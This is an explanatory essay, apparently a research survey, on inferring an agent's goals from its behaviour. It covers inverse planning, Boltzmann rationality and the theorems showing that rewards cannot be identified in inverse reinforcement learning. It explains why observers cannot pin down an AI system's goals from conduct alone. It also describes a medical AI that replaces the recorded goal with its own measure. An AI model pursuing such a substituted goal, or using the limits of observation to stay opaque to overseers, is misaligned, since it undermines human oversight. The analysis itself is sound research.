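# Inferring an AI agent's goals from its actions when observer and agent differ in optimisation ability

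## What it means to infer a goal from action

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it as part of how people understand one another, and computer scientists have written programs that do it. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the observer may be a person or a system. Nearly every account of goal inference assumes that the agent acts sensibly, but the observer can judge what is sensible only by its own understanding. An observer who cannot see the point of an action, or who sees a better action that never occurred to the agent, may infer the wrong goal.

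A woman at a window watches a man cross a yard towards a building with a wall in front of its door. He walks along the wall, goes round the end and comes back on the other side. She concludes that he wants to reach the door, since otherwise the detour would be wasted effort. To infer this, she needs a list of goals he might have (the door, a bench, some exercise) and an idea of which actions are open to him, including the fact that he cannot walk through the wall. She also has to assume that he takes roughly the best available means to his goal. This is the efficient-action assumption, which much of the literature calls the rationality assumption. Without it she could infer very little from his walk, because a man wandering at random would also sometimes go round a wall.

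Suppose the wall has a gap in it, opposite the door. The same walk now counts against the door as the man's goal, since he would have gone through the gap if he wanted to reach it. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested this pair of walls, one solid and one with a hole, and people's judgments of the goal shifted accordingly. The inference depends on what the man could have done instead as well as on the steps he took. If the gap is hard to spot, it also depends on who knows about it.

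### Two stances towards an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known statement of the efficient-action assumption. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical states, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The player could also take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks, but Dennett thought the best chess programs of his day were already too complex for that, even for the people who wrote them. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player asks what the best move would be and expects the machine to make it.

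To predict what a system will do, the observer first decides to treat it as rational, which for Dennett here means only that it is well designed for its goals. She then works out what it ought to know and want, given its place in the world. This is easy with a chess computer, because she can assume that it knows the rules and the position and wants checkmate. With unfamiliar creatures on another planet, Dennett would start from what they need to survive and multiply, because natural selection will have shaped them to pursue it. Finally, she works out which action would best serve those wants, given that knowledge, and predicts that action. The calculation is the same whether or not the machine "really" has beliefs and desires. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops a related idea mathematically, and also treats a goal as part of a description that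 an observer may choose to give.

Dennett's steps run from goals to actions, while goal inference runs from actions to goals. He also does some goal inference when he discusses alien creatures. He takes their desires to be those that would make their behaviour appropriate given their beliefs, and their beliefs to be those that would make it appropriate given their desires. He admits that this is circular, but thinks that the needs of survival, the regularities in behaviour and the assumption of good design limit which beliefs and desires can be attributed to them.

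When such a prediction fails, according to Dennett, people first revise what they took the agent to know, or how they took it to weigh its goals, and only later doubt that it is rational. This order is sensible among people of similar ability. It can go badly wrong against a strong chess program, where a move may look pointless only because the observer looks just two moves ahead, in which case the observer has no reason to revise their view of the program's goals. Dennett acknowledges this in a single clause, where he lists being worse than the computer at finding the best move among the reasons an intentional prediction may fail.

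The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed a simpler version, the teleological stance, to explain how one-year-olds make sense of actions. It leaves out beliefs and desires and relates only an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) connects these through a principle of rational action, which holds that actions bring about goal states by the most efficient means available. Their earlier paper, *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), states more strictly that a goal explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable one towards that goal within the constraints. A small circle's jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle meets this condition, but the same jump with no rectangle in the way does not.

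An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the situation can infer the third. From the goal and a changed situation, she can predict a new action. From the action and the situation, she can infer the goal before the agent reaches it. If she sees the agent jump on its way to a known goal, she can infer a hidden obstacle. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, warn against reading "efficient" as "shortest", since a longer way round may take less effort than squeezing through a narrow opening. The observer therefore needs some idea of how much effort each action takes this particular agent, and misjudging that effort will spoil the inference just as misjudging an obstacle would.

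The two stances differ on how to interpret the man who walks round a wall with a gap in it. On the teleological stance, the gap is a fact about the situation, so the door looks like a poor candidate for his goal. On the intentional stance, he may want the door and not know about the gap. Csibra and Gergely suggest that even adults normally reason about the real situation, which is less work, and consider beliefs only when they have reason to think the agent's picture of the world is wrong. An observer who does consider beliefs must infer both the man's goal and his beliefs from one walk, and different combinations of the two can explain the same walk.

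### The inference as a formula

Baker and colleagues call their account inverse planning. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions; inverse planning starts with actions and asks which goal would have led a planner to them. The first half is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(g | a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g)

Here g is one goal from the observer's list and a is the action she saw. P(g) is the prior, her probability for that goal before seeing the action. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal g would have done a. P(g | a) is the posterior, her probability for the goal after seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so she multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal on the list and then scales the results to add up to one.

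The efficient-action assumption comes in through the likelihood:

P(a | g) = exp(β Q_g(a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ in the choice set, the set of actions or plans from which the observer assumes the agent chose. Q_g(a) is the value of action a for an agent with goal g, counting both the action itself and the best the agent could do afterwards. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in value into ratios of probability. The parameter β, zero or greater, measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. This model of choice is called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same form in physics. Some authors write the formula with a minus sign. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), for example, Q is the cost of the best plan, so a high Q is bad.

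Suppose the man wants either the door or a bench, and the woman initially thinks the two equally likely. He can go round the wall or through the gap, and he goes round. The door is 14 paces away if he goes round and 10 through the gap; the bench is 10 paces away if he goes round and 12 through the gap. Let Q be minus the number of paces.

| β | Chance of going round if he wants the door | Chance of going round if he wants the bench | Her probability for the door afterwards |
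|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 55% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 73% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 98% | 0.03% |

When β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the man wants, so she learns nothing from watching him. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or on several if they tie, and a single suboptimal step nearly rules a goal out. Baker and colleagues describe the trade-off for whole paths, where a high β fits the shortest path very well and an indirect one very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

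If the woman does not know about the gap, her choice set has only one entry. Going round then has probability 1 under both goals, whatever the value of β, so her probability for the door stays at 50%. An observer who knows about the gap reaches a different probability after watching the same walk and applying the same rule.

The prior also matters more than the example shows. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, which the formula represents as a low β, or she may have changed her mind, or she may have had a letter to post on the way to somewhere else. To allow for the last two explanations, their model includes goals that can change and goals with a stop along the way. But a long enough chain of stops will fit any path, so the prior has to make complicated goals less likely. Even an observer who plans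 perfectly would face this problem. It is worse for observers who plan poorly, because they can always invent a stop to explain a step whose real purpose they miss.

Machine learning uses different terms for the same task. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. The Boltzmann formula, applied to every situation, gives the policy that the observer expects of an agent with goal g. A reward function expresses a goal in numbers; in the words of a lecture from McGill University (2024), it "describes desirability of being in a state". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward function from behaviour. IRL goes back to Ng and Russell (2000), who set out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to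 extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, in the hope that it will carry over to new situations where a copied policy would not. Suppose a man crossing a yard to reach a door turns left at a wall. An observer who copies him learns to turn left there, but one who infers that he wants to reach the door can still predict his path after the wall is removed. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same optimal policy, so they had to add rules of thumb for choosing among them. Treating a policy as optimal also requires someone to know what optimal behaviour would look like.

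### The observer's own ability inside the formula

Q_g(a) is written as if it were a fact about the agent, but in practice the observer has to calculate it. According to *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), one estimates the likelihood "by imagining the agent's planning process", so the estimate is only as good as the observer's own planning. Baker and colleagues could ignore this in their experiments because their mazes, 17 squares wide and 9 high, were small enough for an algorithm to find the best route from every square to every goal. Elsewhere, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), an observer who must know the optimal solution for each goal has to compute all of these solutions in advance, including those for goals the agent never had.

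The likelihood depends only on differences in Q, so one can write it in terms of each action's shortfall under goal g, which is the amount by which its value falls below that of the best action in the choice set. The likelihood of an action is then exp(−β × shortfall), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the actions. An action counts against a goal to the extent that it falls short of the best action the observer managed to find for that goal. The inference therefore depends on the optimisation ability of both parties, meaning how well each finds actions that serve a given goal, because the agent's ability shaped the action and the observer's ability sets the standard by which she judges it.

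Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people understand others through a theory of rational action or by running their own planning machinery on the other person's problem. Baker and colleagues say that their models suit either view. On the second view, the inference depends directly on the observer's planning ability, since she can credit the agent only with plans that her own machinery can produce. The inference still depends on her ability on the first view, because even if she assumes that the agent makes the best move, she has to work out which move that is.

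The parameter β allows for imperfect agents, but it only partly accounts for differences in ability. Raising β makes the modelled agent more likely to take the best action by the observer's own calculation, but no value of β describes an agent that does better than the observer's best plan. Lowering β allows for mistakes, but treats each one as independent of the others. Suppose that the man in the yard does want the door, has never noticed the gap, and walks round the wall on three separate days. With β at 0.5, the woman's probability that he wants the door drops to 14% after the first walk and to about 0.4% after the third. She grows surer of the wrong goal because her formula counts the same ignorance three times.

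A high β also magnifies the observer's own mistakes. If she misjudges an action's value under one goal by four paces, she misjudges the odds between that action and any other under that goal by a factor of exp(4β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 3,000 when β is 2. An observer who correctly believes that the agent is very capable but miscalculates will therefore be more confident in her error than one who makes the same mistake but thinks the agent is incompetent.

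### Weaker, stronger and mixed observers

A weaker observer cannot find some of the plans that the agent finds. Suppose a chess player gives up her queen to force mate six moves later. A spectator who sees only two moves ahead finds a large shortfall under the goal of winning, so the formula pushes him towards another explanation, such as that she blundered, wants to lose or is showing off. He would do better to suspect that the move has a point he has missed. That suspicion would be based on her record rather than the move, and it belongs to a different kind of reasoning, which the literature calls Vingean agency.

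A stronger observer makes the opposite error and mistakes an agent's inability for a preference. If a grandmaster assumes efficient action when a beginner captures a pawn instead of playing a mate in two, he must conclude that the beginner cares more about pawns than about winning. Nobody would make that mistake about a chess beginner, because beginners' weaknesses are familiar, but it is easier to make about an unfamiliar agent. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) gives an example in which a robot moves among coloured doors and scattered key parts. A full inverse planner finds a shorter way to collect the parts of the orange key than the robot's route, so it infers that the robot wants the green door. Human observers, who plan less thoroughly, interpret the route differently. The route alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, because that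 depends on how well the robot plans.

A stronger observer can compensate for the difference in ability by deliberately planning worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that plans only part of the way and then replans. When the agent has to turn back for a key it will need at the second door, the observer can attribute the backtracking to shortsightedness and still infer the right goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) also includes errors in execution, where the agent takes a random action with some small probability. A weaker observer cannot compensate in the same way, because she would have to run a better search than she is capable of.

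Often neither the observer nor the agent is the better planner overall. The man in the yard may know of a loose board in the wall, while the woman at the window can see that the side gate, which he believes locked, is open. When he walks away from the gate and towards what looks to her like solid wall, the door seems an unlikely goal, because he is ignoring a good route and heading where she sees none. Modelling him as less capable would explain why he ignores the gate but not why he heads for the wall, and modelling him as more capable, if she knew how, would do the reverse. A single parameter such as β cannot be adjusted in both directions at once. Mixed cases like this are probably the usual ones when a person watches a machine, since skill at one sort of task is a poor guide to skill at another.

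The difference in ability can come from three distinct sources: depth of search, knowledge of the world and the range of options considered. Depth of search is how far ahead a system works out the consequences of an action. Two chess players who see the same board and know the same rules can disagree about the value of a move simply because one of them looked further ahead. Dennett remarks that his prediction of the chess computer's move may depend on whether he thinks it knows that he cannot see four moves ahead. In the formula, depth affects Q_g(a) through the events predicted to follow a.

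The observer and the agent may also differ in their knowledge of the world, meaning what they know about where actions would lead. Many models of goal inference assume this difference away. Baker and colleagues suppose that the agent sees its whole environment, and the observer in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* shares a model of the environment with the agent. Ying and colleagues instead compute Q from the state the agent believes it is in, and the observer infers that belief along with the goal. McGregor and colleagues go further and let goal and environment vary together, so the world in which an action makes sense need not be the real one. This is more realistic, but the observer can be wrong in many more ways.

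The range of options is the choice set itself. An observer can know every relevant fact and still not think of an option. For example, she may know that a chair is rigid and that a door handle turns, but not realise that the chair can jam the handle. If she leaves out an option that would have served some goal better, the action she saw looks more efficient for that goal than it was, and she overestimates the evidence for that goal. If she includes a better option that the agent did not have, she underestimates the evidence. Csibra and Gergely give an example of each error. An observer who interprets actions by simulating them with her own motor system can interpret only actions that she could perform herself. Infants who do not yet know how human bodies work may expect a person to do something impossible because it would be efficient.

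These differences need different remedies. More time to think helps with depth but doesn't supply a missing fact, which somebody has to provide. A missing option may need only one demonstration. Once the woman at the window has seen the man push the loose board aside, she will always count that among the possible actions. Seeing one move of a deep plan may not be enough to understand it. The spectator at the chess game saw the queen go, but he can't say what the move was for until the mate arrives.

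## Theory: what behaviour alone cannot settle

Suppose the woman at the window never miscalculates, has unlimited computing power, knows the yard perfectly, and has a complete record of what the man would do from every spot in it. Even then, she cannot deduce what he wants from the record alone. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless, because it concerns goals that would lead her to treat him the same way. The rest is more serious, because the same record fits both a man who wants to reach the door and one who wants to avoid it.

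### Many rewards for one policy

The oldest difficulty in IRL is that a policy does not determine a reward function. If the man values every spot in the yard equally, every walk is optimal, so a constant reward function accounts for anything he might do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward remains ambiguous even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, so watching for longer does not resolve the ambiguity.

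An observer can rule out the constant function by decree, but plenty of others remain. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, changes none of the man's choices. A less obvious case is potential shaping. Suppose he dislikes stepping onto the grass and enjoys stepping off it by exactly the same amount. Any walk that crosses the grass and leaves it again is worth just what it was worth before. In general, one can replace a reward function R₁ with

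R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state, and Φ any function that attaches a number to each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is what the agent multiplies a reward by for each step of waiting. When γ is below 1, the pleasure of leaving the grass must be a little larger than the displeasure of entering it, much as a lender wants interest.

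*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if the first can be turned into the second by potential shaping, by multiplying by a positive number, and by moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average.

An observer can recover more of an agent's ranking of policies if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, provided that the observer has the right model of those mistakes. An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not how the others compare. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes worse actions less often, so the observer can infer how much worse they are from how often the agent takes them. The agent's full policy determines the ranking of all policies.

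Two rewards that rank all policies alike in one environment are interchangeable there, but they can rank policies differently if the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the effects of actions or the discount factor change, a reward inferred using any of the standard models of choice is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which was meant to infer goals that carry over to new situations.

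### The planner and the reward

A deeper ambiguity appears when the observer does not know how well the agent chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had in mind a machine that watches a human, but their argument applies to any agent. They treat behaviour as the output of two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

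Three such pairs fit the man in the yard equally well:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What someone who wished to help him should do |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the door | He takes the best action for his goal | Clear the way to the door |
| To stay away from the door | He takes the worst action for his goal | Brick up the door |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

The pairs predict the same steps from every spot in the yard. They differ only in what they imply about his interests, which is what the observer wanted to know.

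The general theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The observed policy therefore places no restriction on the reward.

Nor can a cautious helper hedge against this ignorance. Regret is the value lost by following a policy π when the true reward is R:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

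Here V*(R) is the value of the best policy under R, and V^π(R) is the value of the policy the helper follows. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. If the helper cannot rule out any reward function, every policy it could follow therefore risks regret that large.

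Watching the agent in more places does not help either. A record of what the man does in a hundred yards is only a longer policy, and the theorem applies to it too. To calculate the probability of π given R, a Bayesian observer has to sum over planners, weighting each by her prior probability for it. Without those weights, the likelihood is undefined. The Boltzmann formula puts all the weight on one kind of planner.

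### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is a proof that preferring simple explanations does not work when inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Scientists usually rely on that preference to choose among the endless rival explanations of any data. It is also why one naturally wants to reject, as needlessly complicated, the bizarre hypothesis that a man always does the worst thing for his own goals.

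They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that produces the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.

The next step is to build pairs out of the policy, also with short instructions. One consists of the planner that always returns π together with a reward of zero everywhere. Another uses a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Reversing the sign of that reward, and having the planner look for the lowest reward instead of the highest, gives one more. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. They all yield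 π, and each is only slightly longer than π. If (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits, then for each degenerate pair (p′, R′)

K(p′, R′) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest available.

For a similar reason, an observer cannot rule out the opposite of the true goal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) gives a program for (−p, −R), so an observer can hardly use simplicity to tell an agent's goal from its opposite.

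The constant c depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to give the true pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the proof to languages that can express these few operations briefly, which covers any language designed without that pair in mind. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, but the problem remains. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs above, but not a mixture in which the man follows blind habit in one half of the yard and greedily collects rewards for obeying his own policy in the other.

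They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because a sensible account of a person has to quantify every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible division of those people into planner and reward would have to include the strength of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

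This is open to doubt, because the shortest program for a man's behaviour may be a description of how his brain produces it, including the planner and reward. Even then, the true pair would be only about as simple as the degenerate ones. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of a few bits could make either the true pair or a degenerate one more probable, but which one would depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the man.

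According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. She cannot learn these from observation, since every observation fits all the competing pairs of reward function and planner. One such assumption is that people seldom do the exact opposite of what would serve them. The efficient-action assumption is another, and it is very strong.

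### The easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post on the website Arbital. To make the task as easy as he can, he gives the observer unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thinks the problem is wide open even in this form.

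The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a better predictive model adds nothing. A machine that used the table could only copy her. To do better than her by her own standards, it has to distinguish the parts of her behaviour that express what she wants from those that are mistakes. This requires a model of her errors, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Similarly, a chess coach with a record of every game a pupil will ever play still has to decide whether the pupil gives up pawns out of carelessness or because she enjoys open positions.

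Ordinary machine learning cannot fit such an error model, because its usual test is accuracy, and every division of the behaviour into wishes and mistakes is equally accurate. Most error models in IRL add random noise with a bias towards better actions. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. He expects that describing how they depart from rationality would be about as hard as describing their whole behaviour. Cognitive science might one day supply the answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

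He does allow that the problem can be solved in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. This does not extend to designing a city or running a company, because the consequences spread well beyond any simple domain.

### How wrong can the model of the agent be?

Every model of a real agent is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right goal. Skalse and Abate formalise this question with two functions from rewards to policies: g, which describes how the agent actually chooses its policy, and f, which describes how the observer believes it does. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is robust to the error if any R_h inferred this way must be equivalent to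 R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

Their 2023 paper examines optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, three models that together cover most of IRL. Under maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for spreading its choices over many actions.

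| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates if she needs only the optimal policies | Errors it tolerates if she needs the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; it fails even when correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β, and nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and some others with no simple description | A wrong α, and nothing else |

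The Boltzmann model tolerates errors best. An observer who assumes the wrong β infers the right reward on the wrong scale, which does no harm if she knows the agent's full policy and can choose any reward function. The woman at the window saw only one walk and had to choose between two fixed goals, so a wrong β misled her about their odds. The tolerance also covers only agents whose most likely action is the best one, which excludes a man who always goes round the wall because he has never noticed the gap.

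None of the three models is robust to errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error of this kind would lead to a reward with similar optimal policies, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that even a small error can lead to a reward with dissimilar optimal policies.

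To do so they needed a distance between reward functions. Theirs runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Any real preference lies at distance 0.5 from complete indifference. They call a model f ε-robust to g if the inferred reward always lies within ε of the true one, along with some conditions that exclude odd cases. Their theorem on discounting can then be stated as follows:

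*Let f_γ be a model of choice whose policies do not change under potential shaping with discount factor γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make some difference to what happens next, whichever discount factor one uses to measure the distance.*

All three standard models meet the condition, and the two discount factors may be as close as one likes.

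An example with three places, adapted from theirs, shows why. The man can go straight to the door or stop at the bench on the way, and he goes straight there. His true discount factor is 0.95, but the observer thinks it is 0.9. Under hypothesis A, he gets 1 point for the direct route and nothing for the detour. Hypothesis B is the same except that he also loses 90 points on going to the bench and gains 100 on leaving it for the door, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later 100 points are worth 90 when he decides to go to the bench. They exactly cancel the loss, so the observer cannot tell A from B. With the true factor of 0.95, they are worth 95, and under B the detour would be worth 5 points, against 1 for the direct route. If the observer settles on B, she therefore attributes to the man a goal that would have led him to stop at the bench.

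A better estimate of the discount factor does not remove the danger. If the true factor were 0.901, payments of 9,000 and 10,000 would still make the detour worth 10 points, compared with 1 for the direct route.

Errors about the effects of actions cause similar problems. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to move it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. The two functions lead to identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a firm floor, where every step goes straight, the agent goes right under the first function and left under the second. The same problem arises when the floor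 is firm but the agent believes it is slippery, because its policy is then based on different effects from those the observer uses.

Even a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. With β at 1, a man who values the door 0.01 points above the bench chooses it 50.25% of the time, and a man with the reverse preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point can therefore mistake one man for the other. Skalse and Abate concede that this matters little when the agent is nearly indifferent. But requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because nearly all of that size can lie in parts that cancel out, like the payments at the bench.

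These are worst-case results, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if one of them is as implausible as a man losing 9,000 points for visiting a bench and gaining 10,000 for leaving it. If the observer may exclude such goals in advance, some of the negative theorems no longer apply. For example, Skalse and Abate mention that a wrong discount factor does no harm if the reward function rewards only a single transition. But the observer must not exclude the true goal, which is easier to ensure for a man in a yard than for an unfamiliar agent. The theorems do not establish how large the errors usually are, and simulations are a better guide to that.

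### Predicting conduct without naming the goal

An observer might not need to know an AI agent's goal if she could predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far the agent's past behaviour allows this, under assumptions that favour the observer. She sees the results of the agent's decisions and how each scores on the agent's own measure of success. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected score according to its world model, an internal account of what causes what. That model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment, a property the paper calls grounding. The only thing the observer doesn't know is the rest of the world model.

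In the running example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. All of these patients do well on B, and half do well on A. The system then moves to a group of patients who all take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the system prefer?

The preference gap is the share of patients whom the system expects to do well on B, minus the share it expects to do well on A. The 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap. The data don't show how the other 60% would fare at that level. The system may believe that all of them would do well on A and none on B, or the reverse, so they contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The gap therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer cannot rule out either treatment.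 Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match all the training data but favour different treatments. In one, B works for 80% of patients and A for 20%; in the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%.

Without the data, the gap could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The data narrowed that range, and in some cases they can narrow it enough to be useful. If 90% of the training patients had been at the level in question, with the same rates of success, the gap would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. Her predictions are good to the extent that the new environment resembles cases she has already seen.

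Weaker assumptions widen the range again. If the world model matches the training data only approximately, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55 in their calculation. If the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, no decision is ever ruled out. The most informative case for goal inference is a system that has adopted its own measure of health in place of the recorded one. If its measure agrees with the recorded one at least 90% of the time when the recorded one shows a patient doing well, the lower limit is −0.64. If there is no known link between the two measures, the lower limit is −1 and the behaviour is useless for prediction. So even predicting conduct requires some prior knowledge of how the agent's goal relates to the one its developers can measure.

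### Better experiments, inside knowledge and everyday success

Experiments can resolve some of the ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. She could move the bench, extend the wall or block the gap, and see what the man does each time. Ambiguities of scale remain, which Amin and Singh regard as superficial. They call the rest experimental and prove that the right choice of environments eliminates it. Cao and colleagues show that when an agent's reward includes a bonus for varied choices, the observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from the agent's behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the idea of choosing environments into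 a procedure that picks them one after another for a human expert.

All of this work assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses its actions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment the observer devises. Under that assumption, moving the bench can show whether a man wants the bench or the door. Without it, a man who walks to the door might instead want to avoid the door and always choose the worst action for that goal. No rearrangement of the yard would reveal this, because he would take the same walk as a man who wants the door and acts optimally. The assumption also becomes less believable as the experiments become more informative, because the observer needs to use unfamiliar yards, where a man who crosses a familiar one flawlessly may make mistakes.

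Knowledge of how the agent works is a more promising remedy, because it goes beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing as if he had that hand, and she calls. Her call could mean that she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or that she wants to charm Bob by losing to him and has judged from his manner that she will probably lose. An observer who could read her decision procedure might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, which would suggest that she wants money. If it instead estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below one half, that would suggest she wants to charm Bob. The observer would still have to establish that the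 quantity labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and quantities in a brain have no labels.

Knowing how an agent was trained only partly resolves the ambiguity about its goals, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and many goals lead to the same behaviour in the training situations. Humans present a similar problem. Christiano remarks that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by asking what a person wants. A training history can still make some goals much more probable than others, and it may justify the kind of assumed link between measured and actual goals that Bellot and colleagues need for their bounds.

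People infer one another's goals every day and mostly get by. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Workable assumptions therefore exist, at least for people judging people. But everyday success is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it consists of correct predictions, and the three accounts of the man in the yard predict equally well. Much of it also concerns narrow matters like doors and benches, where almost any sensible error model works.

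The shared assumptions also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

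## Theory: observers who plan worse, or better, than the agent

Even an observer who calculated perfectly would need assumptions about how the agent chooses. Real observers also calculate badly, and some of them know it. A weak chess player watching a champion has no reason to think his own idea of the best move is a good guide to the champion's, so he should not treat it as one in the inverse-planning formula. But he does know that the champion sees more than he does, and he needs a way to use that knowledge.

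### Expecting the result without foreseeing the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this player's position in *Belief in Intelligence*. He believes that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than "Mr. G", a grandmaster, but he is too weak a player to see the difference in their moves. His best guess for either man's next move is the one that looks best to him, so he predicts the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his prediction of how the game will end. A passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through a city she doesn't know is in a similar position. She cannot predict his turns, but she is confident of arriving because she knows that he wants her to catch her flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

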